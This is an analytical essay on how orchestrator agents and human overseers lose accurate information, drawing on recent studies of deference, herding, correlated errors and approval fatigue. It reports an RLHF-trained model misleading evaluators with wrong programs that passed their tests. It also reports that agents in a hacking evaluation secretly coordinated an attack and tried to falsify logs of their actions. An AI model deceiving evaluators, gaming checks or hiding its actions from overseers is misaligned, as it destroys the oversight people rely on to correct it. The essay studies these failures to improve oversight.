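Wang's experiment comes closest, because the first request included the audit team's expected figure. When the client offered an explanation but no documents, all five GPT-6 settings gave almost exactly that figure. This was reasonable, since auditors shouldn't accept a client's word alone, but an agent that simply repeated its superiors' expectation would have given the same answer. The models moved away from the team's figure when the client supplied documents, so they weren't only repeating it.

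A direct test would hold the finding constant and change only the orchestrator's stated opinion. Researchers could give a subagent the results of 40 software tests, three of which failed, and ask it whether the software is safe to adopt. In some runs the orchestrator would say that it expects the software to be safe, in others that it expects problems, and in the rest it would give no opinion. Since the test results are always the same, any consistent difference between the three groups of reports must come from the opinion.

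The subagent should report the number of failed tests separately from its conclusion. It might reasonably soften the conclusion if the orchestrator seems to know that the three failures are unimportant, but that wouldn't justify omitting them. In the earlier sales example, the number of failures corresponds to the worker's finding of 10, and the conclusion to his belief of 13.3.

An experiment can isolate the effect of the orchestrator's position by having some subagents hear the same opinion from an agent that won't receive or judge the report. Suppose subagents leave the failures out of 5 percent of reports when nobody gives an opinion, 10 percent when an uninvolved agent says it expects the software to be safe, and 18 percent when the orchestrator says so. Five of the extra 13 percentage points would then come from hearing the opinion at all, and eight from the orchestrator's position.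 Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent with 80 percent probability would take about 435 runs in each condition, which would cost far less with AI agents than with civil servants.

In a second version, the subagent would run the tests itself. If it expects the software to be safe, it may stop after ten tests and truthfully report that it found no failures. The orchestrator would be just as badly informed, but here a rule against misstating results wouldn't help. The orchestrator would have to keep its opinion to itself or ask for the full log.

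Researchers could then add consequences, as Agachan and colleagues also suggest. They could tell some subagents that the orchestrator discards reports it finds unconvincing, and tell others that an independent program will compare their reports with the log. Wang's results with career hints suggest that an obvious threat or bribe may make a model more careful, so the consequences should look like ordinary features of the job.

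The researchers should also test a case where the software is sound but the orchestrator expects faults. Some of Wang's models gave in only when pushed toward caution, and a subagent with that habit would appear honest in a test for false reassurance alone.

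## Experiments on AI orchestrators: what they do with the reports they receive

An orchestrator can leave out the most important part of an honest report when it passes the report on. For example, a subagent may write that the tests passed on the 12 files it could open, and the orchestrator may tell its user only that the tests passed. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RI-Bench, a benchmark for measuring such failures. "RI" stands for role integrity, meaning that an agent still does what its role requires when it works from its subordinates' material.

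The researchers fixed all of the subordinates' material in advance. They could then change one feature of it, keep the case the same and see whether the senior agent's output changed. Eight models played the senior roles in 12,392 episodes, in three settings based on real institutions and their public records:

- **Peer review.** An area chair reads a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with four reviews and the authors' reply, and recommends accepting or rejecting it. A programme chair then decides. Both should weigh the reviewers' arguments instead of counting votes.
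- **Court.** A judge rules on a US Supreme Court case. One side's argument misstates a fact about the case's history, such as what the lower court decided, but the record is correct. The judge should check the argument against the record.
- **Parliament.** The chair of a British parliamentary committee writes a report from witnesses' written evidence. Two witnesses each attach two limitations to a main claim, such as a small sample or a short time period. The chair should pass the limitations on.

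### One episode, step by step

In one example, another AI model has written four new reviews of a paper that ICLR accepted. Three recommend rejection, with scores of 3, 3 and 2, and their comments are general enough to fit many papers. The fourth recommends acceptance and discusses specific parts of the paper.

The area-chair agent gets a folder with the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply, along with tools to list, search and read the files. It writes a summary that recommends, say, rejecting the paper. The programme-chair agent receives the summary and the same files, and rejects the paper. Xie and colleagues count this as following the majority, because the decision agrees with three vague reviews and contradicts both a detailed review and the conference's real decision.

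In a control episode with the same paper, three detailed reviews favour acceptance and one vague review opposes it. For 84 of 118 papers, GLM-5.3 agreed with the real decision in the control episode but followed the vague majority against it in the other episode. It never did the reverse, so chance can't explain the pattern.

### What the senior agents got wrong

Senior agents repeated the planted error in only 2.9 percent of court rulings, but much more often in the other two settings. The table gives percentages for runs with only a job title and for runs in which the prompt also listed the role's duties. One of the programme chair's duties was to override any recommendation that merely tallied votes.

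| Model | Followed the vague majority: title only | With duties | Made the same decision from the paper alone | Dropped both limitations from a cited claim: title only | With duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38 | 29 | 21 | 48 | 29 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43 | 23 | 29 | 65 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47 | 30 | 40 | 44 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50 | 36 | 36 | 45 | 33 |
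| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 25 | 35 | 34 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66 | 27 | 42 | 60 | 61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 71 | 33 | 25 | 57 | 34 |
| All eight | 48 | 28 | 31 | 47 | 33 |

An agent may dislike a paper for its own reasons, so the middle column shows how often each one went against the conference's decision without reviews. Opus did so just as often without reviews as with them, so the vague majority doesn't seem to have influenced it. GLM-5.3's rate rose from 25 percent without reviews to 71 percent with them. It ranks third of the eight models on a general index of ability, so a capable model isn't necessarily a good judge of its subordinates' reports.

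Removing every score hardly changed the results, so the agents weren't just averaging scores. When two detailed reviews disagreed with two vague ones, agents sided with the detailed pair more often than their own reading of the paper would predict. But they followed vague reviews more often as the vague majority grew. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, agents followed the vague majority 28 percent of the time when it was two to one, 53 percent at three to one and 62 percent at four to one.

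It is less clear that following the majority was a mistake. In a pilot study, two specialists checked the reviews of four papers. They found that the lone dissenter's individual points were accurate more often than the majority's. But one specialist judged the majority side better grounded overall on all four papers, and the other judged it so on three. The conference's actual decision may also have been wrong.

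Listing the duties cut how often agents followed the majority from 48 to 28 percent. But it also made them less willing to follow a detailed majority that agreed with the real decision, which they did in 91 percent of control episodes, down from 99. By these figures, the duties bring agents' decisions closer to the conference's only if the majority disagrees with the conference more than about 29 percent of the time. In a separate set of 119 real submissions with three-to-one splits, the majority disagreed with the final decision 22 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers differ, but a general instruction to be independent may do as much harm as good.

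A second tier of review added almost nothing. A programme chair given only a job title agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 episodes. Both chairs read the same files and the same model seems to have played both, so they might have agreed just as often if the programme chair had never seen the area chair's recommendation. The high rate of agreement therefore doesn't by itself show rubber-stamping.

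The models may have done well in court because the cases are real and they remembered the correct facts from training, without checking the record. Most rulings also stated the correct fact without mentioning that one side had got it wrong. Those rulings were sound, but readers wouldn't learn from them which side's statements to distrust. When the duties were listed, judges openly corrected the error in 25 percent of rulings, up from 9 percent.

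The parliamentary figures depend heavily on who scores the claims. Three human annotators scored a sample of cited claims, and their estimates of the share that had lost both limitations ranged from 14 to 85 percent. An AI model scored the full set, and its rate on the sample was 47 percent, the same as the annotators' majority verdict. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often caveats disappear.

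### The same effect from a different cause

A minister who reads the committee's report is in much the same position as a ruler whose officials have shaded the figures. Suppose a witness writes that a scheme cut hospital waiting times by a fifth in a six-month trial at nine clinics, but the committee reports only that the scheme cut waiting times by a fifth. The minister has no reason to doubt this and may extend the scheme to the whole country.

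But the usual causes are missing. The witnesses' statements were fixed documents, so nobody could slant them to please the chair, and each one stated its limitations. The chair, a senior agent, punished no one and stated no opinion that anyone could flatter. In a typical episode it opened every file, but it still left out information that had reached it intact.

Summarising is a more likely cause than deference, because a claim is shorter and easier to use without its limitations. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests handoffs between agents in which a summary can drop a firm restriction or reduce it to a caveat, and others in which repeated agreement makes an objection look like consensus. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that is uncertain between several answers can have to pass on just one, which the next agent then treats as settled.

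Promising not to punish messengers would not fix this, because the messengers have already delivered their reports. Xie and colleagues also had no comparison without a hierarchy. A single model with no senior title might drop just as many limitations when asked to summarise the same evidence.

### Groups that don't combine what they know

An orchestrator can also lose information by asking its subagents only for recommendations. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know three strengths of candidate A and one strength of candidate B. Each also knows one further strength of B that the others don't. Every agent therefore knows three strengths of A and two of B, and prefers A. Together they know five strengths of B, so B is the better choice, but all four would honestly recommend A.

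Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when group members must pool facts that only some of them hold to find the right answer. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of experiments on people, which found that groups spend much more time discussing what everybody knows than what only one member knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts hidden-profile tasks for AI agents. A single agent can solve these tasks when it has all the facts, so when a group fails, the fault should lie in how its members share information.

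Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such tests on groups of four agents that discussed two options and then voted. According to its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5, the best-performing model, did so about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other Claude models were right only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The facts that all their members knew had pointed them to the wrong option, and discussion didn't correct the mistake.

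These groups had no leader, so the results don't show what an orchestrator would have done. In a separate experiment, Anthropic told large groups of agents to build a computer game and in some runs named one agent chief executive. Having a chief executive made little difference, but the games were bad under every arrangement.

An orchestrator can't solve the problem just by paying more attention to dissenters. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar when it contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. The scout that disagreed with the others was wrong in this test, but in a hidden profile the lone dissenter has the decisive fact, so making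 an agent trust every report more, or less, would help with one problem and worsen the other.

### What earlier answers do to later ones

If an orchestrator consults its subagents one at a time and shows each what the others said, the first few answers can decide the result. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this with 168,480 agents built on 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose without knowing what others had chosen. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the songs listed either in random order or from most to least popular.

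To measure how far the counts changed the outcome, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ *p* log(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is a song's share of all recommendations when agents could see the counts, *q* is its share when they couldn't, and the sum runs over all the songs. If the counts make no difference, D is zero. The models' average D was about nine times that of people in a similar 2006 experiment when the list was in random order, and about four times when popular songs came first.

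In 15 of 16 groups of people, later choices also matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. With popular songs listed first, the models showed no such improvement on average, and for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

The comparison with people is loose, because the people listened to real recordings and the models only read lyrics. Stronger models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when popular songs came first. There was no right song to pick, and a popular song may well be a good one, so following the count wasn't necessarily foolish. But it means that 700 recommendations collected this way may reflect the judgement of the first 30 agents.

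The source of an opinion also affects whether models adopt it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them how friends, experts or other AI models had supposedly answered. When nine experts unanimously gave the wrong answer to a reading question, the models followed them 36.5 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for nine AI models. When one expert and one AI model disagreed, the tested models seldom changed their own answers, but when they did, they switched to the expert's answer in 81 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the type of question.

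An orchestrator might therefore side with an expert user who expects some software to be safe over a subagent that finds a fault, even though only the subagent has examined the code. But deferring to experts is usually sensible, and the models in this experiment could not have known that these experts were right only half the time. The models also saw only answers, without the reasons for them. An orchestrator may be less likely to ignore a subagent that quotes the faulty line of code.

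Subagents may not know they have an orchestrator. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, put five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in groups with a visible leader, no leader, or a hidden coordinator that edited messages and presented the changes as policy updates. When the agents discussed an ethical dilemma and all had lengthy ethical instructions, groups with a hidden coordinator scored nearly one standard deviation higher on what Fukui calls dissociation than groups with a visible leader.

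That name is too strong. The index combines the proportion of private monologue with counts of certain words, so it measures what the agents wrote, not an inner state. The hidden coordinator wrote the most monologue, but Fukui had told it in its prompt that the others didn't know it existed, so it may just have been staying out of sight. Fukui also had groups review a software specification with three planted errors, and every group found at least one. On this evidence, hiding the orchestrator didn't make the work worse. But the scoring was crude. It counted keywords and registered at least one hit in all 60 specifications that had no planted errors.

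### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Asking every subagent separately prevents herding, but their answers may still not be independent, because agents built on one model can make the same mistake without communicating. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time chose the same name for their branch of the code.

Suppose five copies of a model answer yes-or-no questions. On one question in ten, a shared misconception makes them all wrong. On the rest, each copy is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each copy is then right 81 percent of the time overall. If all their errors were independent, with the same accuracy, fewer than one in a thousand unanimous answers would be wrong. With the shared misconceptions, 16 percent of unanimous answers are wrong.

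A standard formula, given in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), converts *N* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges, even when unanimous, provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. This implies an average correlation between two judges (*ρ*, or rho) of about 0.21. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones.

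More votes can also make the answer worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. An orchestrator that relied on a majority vote would often have rejected a subagent's correct answer.

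One remedy is to use models from different families, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. *Hidden Clones* (2026) argues that many votes from one family can count as little more than one, assuming that models from the same family make more similar errors than models from different families. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) finds no such pattern. Shared errors exceeded what independent mistakes would produce by 10.3 points for models with a common origin and by 11.6 points for unrelated ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also finds that family didn't explain the shared errors, although two versions of one judge that differed only in a random training setting were more alike than average. Mixing models is probably better than polling exact copies, but an orchestrator shouldn't assume that the mixed models' errors are independent.

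Stalin wrongly treated many agreeing warnings as the product of a single British campaign. But an orchestrator that receives the same report from ten copies of one model would often be right to count them as little more than one. It would learn more by giving its subagents different evidence to examine.

### Checks that a ruler can't use

An orchestrator can detect flattery by starting two copies of a subagent, telling only one of them what it expects, and comparing their reports. It can then rely on the copy that wasn't told. A ruler can't do the same, because he can't find two ministers who differ only in whether they have heard his opinion.

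Researchers have tested only part of this idea. Hashemi and colleagues took the agents that had chosen songs without seeing any counts and randomly split them into two halves. The halves recommended nearly the same songs in nearly the same proportions. Asking many copies this way therefore gives a stable answer, but not always a correct one. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 copies will be right only about 2 percent of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit when models estimated quantities. Copies of a model varied independently around its typical answer, so averaging reduced the variation but couldn't remove the model's typical error. None of these agents knew what an orchestrator hoped to hear, so the studies don't show how well paired copies would expose flattery.

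An orchestrator may also be able to read everything a subagent did, whereas a ruler seldom sees a complete record of how a minister arrived at his report. But the instructions in *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates subagents automatically, call for the record of a subagent's work to be reduced to a summary of five to ten bullet points. Having the full text isn't enough either, since RI-Bench's committee chairs read every submission and still left out the limitations.

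Looking for evidence that settles a particular claim seems more useful. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a checking agent that inspects the computer another agent used, or the recorded logs if the computer is no longer available. In one case, a user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips. Two other AI judges passed the work, but the checking agent looked in the media store and found the mistake. In another case, both judges failed an agent that had done its job, and the checking agent confirmed its success from the app's database. This kind of check catches false claims and also protects honest subagents. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

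A designer can also rerun an orchestrator's decision with the subordinates' opinions reversed, which no ruler can do with a decision to go to war. Xie and colleagues used this test to discover that some chairs were following the majority, because their decisions changed while the paper under review stayed the same. They used it to compare models, but a company could run it on a sample of its own orchestrator's decisions.

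Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested three defences against bad advice and found that hiding which model had written a report worked most consistently. A ruler could use the same defence by having someone remove the names from his officials' reports.

A mechanical rule might preserve caveats better than another instruction would. Each subagent could list its limitations in a separate field, and an ordinary program could reject any final report that omitted them. A frightened minister would leave that field blank, but the witnesses in RI-Bench always stated their limitations. Xie and colleagues tested only instructions, and even with these, a third of the cited claims appeared without either limitation.

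## People overseeing a more capable AI: experiments and field records

A person who oversees an AI may approve wrong work because the AI is usually right, checking takes time, and objecting can annoy colleagues or hurt a career. A capable AI may also argue so well that the overseer believes a wrong answer.

Only the worry about colleagues and careers closely resembles a courtier's motive. An overseer who finds the AI's arguments convincing sincerely agrees with it, and one who trusts a reliable AI or has no time to check it isn't trying to please it.

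### What a record of approvals leaves out

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. The overseer examines 100 at random and approves the rest unread. About 5 of the 100 are wrong, and he catches 60 percent of those, or 3. He approves the other 997 outputs. Anyone who reads the record will see an error rate of 0.3 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent.

A much better AI with a more diligent overseer would leave the same record. If only 5 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong and the overseer examined all 1,000 with the same skill, he would again catch 3.

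Someone who knew that he examined a random tenth of the outputs and caught 60 percent of the errors in them could calculate the true total of 50 errors (3 ÷ 0.1 ÷ 0.6). But a log of approvals contains neither figure. Even with both, three caught errors are too few for a precise estimate, because a true error rate from about 1 to 14 percent could plausibly produce them.

An overseer who checks less as the AI improves isn't necessarily lazy. At an error rate of 5 percent, he has to examine about 33 outputs to catch one error, which takes five and a half hours at ten minutes each. At 0.5 percent, catching one error takes about 56 hours. Unless the remaining errors are much more harmful, he has good reason to check less, but the record then becomes an even poorer guide to how often the AI is wrong.

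### How often people follow wrong advice

People usually resist wrong advice when they can check it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of a plane's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

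On the easier pictures, participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI was wrong on these pictures, members of the public switched to its answer about 18 percent of the time and cadets about 8 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI. Some of the people who didn't switch had probably already made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer, so the rate of switching among people who started out right must have been higher.

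Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people distrust algorithms more often than they trust them too much. But that figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. The analysis covers 1,592 trials by members of the public, about the number of easier trials in which an AI gave any advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 percent = 1,580).

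Neither group switched much more often for an AI than for a human analyst, so most of the switching looks like ordinary willingness to take advice rather than automation bias.

Specialists make similar mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI by moving their estimate across a 25 percent threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

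The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer.

### Learning whether an adviser is reliable

An overseer who can't check each answer might still learn over time how far to trust an AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of the questions with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for a wrong one with others. In the fifth,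 it always disagreed with the student.

The table gives the share of students who adopted the AI's answer in that last conversation. In the first two rows, the student had felt unsure about the question, and the AI's answer was right about half the time. In the last two, the student had been right and about 95 percent confident, so the AI's answer was always wrong.

| Student's position | Did the student learn the right answer after each conversation? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
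|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be chance. With feedback, students learned to discount an adviser that was always wrong, though it still persuaded many of those who felt unsure. But feedback seems to have made an adviser with a good record more dangerous. An AI that had been right four times talked two-thirds of students out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Its record made trusting it reasonable, and a real overseer whose AI has been right hundreds of times has a much stronger reason to trust it.

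Students who got feedback noticed when the AI was often wrong, but they rated honest error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely causes. An overseer who can't tell the two apart might respond to deception by giving the AI better data.

Much of the AI's influence came from the conversation. Among confident students, 42 percent of those who discussed the question with the AI adopted its answer, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only a one-line message stating it. In another experiment, students followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human ones 65 percent. Automation bias could explain the difference, but the AI may just have argued better.

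These students had less reason to be careful than a radiologist or an auditor, and most AI systems aren't instructed to defend a wrong answer. The results show how poorly people can judge an adviser when they don't learn the outcomes, but not how often an ordinary AI would mislead them.

### Wrong answers that persuade

A model can become better at misleading people without being told to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and earned more if they judged correctly. After the model was trained with one set of human ratings, evaluators approved 6 percentage points more of its answers, although it was barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong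 both before and after training, the share of its answers they approved rose from 41 to 65 percent.

The researchers repeated the test with computer programs, giving ten students ten minutes to judge each one. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The students accepted wrong programs 18 percentage points more often after the model's training. The model had learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

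Prendergast's payment rule applies here, since the model was rewarded for satisfying a superior who couldn't fully check its work. But these models were very small by today's standards, and the evaluators had only a few minutes to judge a long passage or a difficult program. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether evaluators given an hour would have been misled as often.

Later models argue much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about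 eight hours. On a 100-point scale, the debaters shifted people's agreement 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still fell about 4 points short. The AI normally replied almost at once with nearly 300 words. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

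The people in these chats weren't checking anything, and most policy questions have no answer that a researcher could mark as wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it, but they didn't test it. The source of the advantage still matters for oversight, because an overseer who questions an output and gets 300 words of plausible detail within a second can't verify each claim before deciding. An organisation could require the AI to defend its work briefly, which should make it less persuasive, but a short defence may leave out the limitations the overseer most needs to know.

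### What users of coding agents approve

Developers of AI agents have records of what people do at work, where mistakes have consequences for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Someone who read every request would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent were safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

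Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to contradict it. A plan comes at a natural pause and concerns what the user wants, whereas a request to run a command interrupts the work and is usually harmless. When users readily approve commands, it looks more like boredom than submission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

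To measure how much people miss, the company had an outside firm pay 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated command checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

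Anthropic published these results to promote that program, and the testers had none of their own files at risk. A developer who could lose a week's work might look more closely. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall during a session, because the stakes didn't change.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports that, in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent work without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* says experienced users step in when something seems unusual.

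Watching and interrupting may be better supervision than approving every step. But a turn can last much longer when the agent doesn't stop to ask, so experienced users, who interrupt 9 percent of turns, could still be interrupting less than newer users for the same amount of work. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have trusted the agent from the beginning.

### Twice the output and the same revert rate

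Approval data from one mid-sized software firm show what can happen to checking when output grows. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, and chose merged pull requests as the measure. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026.

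By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1 times but its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human reviewers looked at 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

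The usual signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. These figures are consistent with the AI's code being good and the old level of review being unnecessary. They could also mean that reviewers had stopped looking, because a reviewer who approves everything keeps the merge rate high, and developers reverse a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault.

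Suppose 4 percent of merged changes contain a serious fault, and developers find and reverse half of those, or 2 percent of all changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8 percent but developers find only a quarter of them, they still reverse 2 percent of all changes, while the number of undiscovered faults per hundred changes triples from 2 to 6.

He and colleagues also looked for hidden faults by checking what developers submitted in the two weeks after merging a change labelled as AI-written. The developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the code base than a new feature. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the method would miss faults that take months to appear or that someone else repairs.

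Review at this firm became thinner because there was more to review overall, and reviewers don't seem to have deferred to the AI in particular. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-labelled ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge once review began.

Career pressure may have contributed. Reviewers who blocked a change held back the number the technology chief used to judge success. Elsewhere, He and colleagues note, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. Refusing to use a tool is different from objecting to its output, but an engineer who has seen colleagues dismissed may not make the distinction. The study has no data on whether anyone kept quiet for this reason.

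Studies of public code disagree about whether AI-written changes get less scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, AI-assisted changes typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than other changes. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes by four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than changes by people. These findings can all be true, since a few long arguments can raise the average number of comments while most changes get none.

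### What overseers did not learn in time

Overseers can also fail because they never see the behaviour they should object to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and organised the attack together. The people responsible for them did not learn in time that the agents were in contact or had gone well beyond their task. Some agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which an overseer would normally rely on afterwards.

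The agents didn't ask anyone to approve the attack, so automation bias and fear of objecting don't explain it. Information the overseers needed existed but didn't reach them soon enough, which put them closer to the position Stalin would have been in without Fitin's warnings.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine in its investigation and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls often unreliable. It also discloses that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it was aware of the risk of discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing the report, though METR stands by its conclusions. An investigator who needs the goodwill of the company under investigation is in a similar position to a courtier, except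 that the power is held by the company rather than its AI.

### When deference deprives an AI of correction

Frightened officials misinform their ruler. A person who defers to the AI he oversees misinforms his employer and its customers, but his deference may not affect the AI, which would produce the same outputs whether or not he read them. His deference degrades the AI's information only if the AI or its developer learns from his responses. The AI might adjust its work during a task when he objects, or the developer might train it on his approvals, as OpenAI used users' ratings in the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

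In the earlier example, the overseer approved 997 outputs, 47 of which were wrong. If the developer trained on those approvals, it would reward 47 of the 50 errors.

It also matters which errors the overseer catches. Suppose that 30 of the 50 are obvious and 20 are subtle, and that he catches every obvious error he examines but no subtle ones. His catch rate is still 60 percent. The developer then trains the AI until the obvious errors disappear. The true error rate falls from 5 to 2 percent, but the overseer now finds nothing wrong however many outputs he examines, so the developer can no longer use his approvals to identify the remaining errors. If a subtle error looks more convincing than the right answer, further training could make such errors more common, as it seems to have done in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

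The overseer matters less where a test run or a biopsy will reveal the mistake anyway. Deference does the most damage on questions where human judgement is the only feedback, such as whether a legal argument is fair or a research plan is worth pursuing. Overseers also have the least chance to learn how reliable the AI is on these questions, because nobody tells them afterwards who was right.

An organisation can test how closely its overseers check by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. A hospital could slip in scans whose diagnosis it already knows and count how many wrong readings its radiologists approve. It could then adjust its recorded error rate for what they miss, at least for the kinds of error it planted.

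None of these studies involved an AI that could punish its overseers. If an AI could, their position would be much more like that of courtiers. For example, a company might let an AI assign work, rate employees and recommend whom to dismiss, while asking the same employees to report its mistakes. An employee who found a mistake would have to consider whether reporting it might hurt her rating. Fear of retaliation could keep her silent even if the AI never retaliated. If the company used these reports to correct the AI, her silence would leave the mistake in place. And if the AI rated people who disagreed with it as less accurate, the company might replace them with people who disagreed less.

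How much the AI lost would depend on what it needed to learn from people. It could test its own code or count the stock in a warehouse without asking anyone. It would have more trouble finding out whether employees thought its decisions were fair or what they wanted it to do, and there Kuran's preference falsification would apply to an AI much as it does to a dictator. The AI might discount praise from people it had power over, but like Hiero it would still lack their honest opinion. The company could avoid much of the problem by keeping decisions about overseers' pay and jobs away from the AI they oversee, and by sending their objections to someone whose performance the AI doesn't evaluate.
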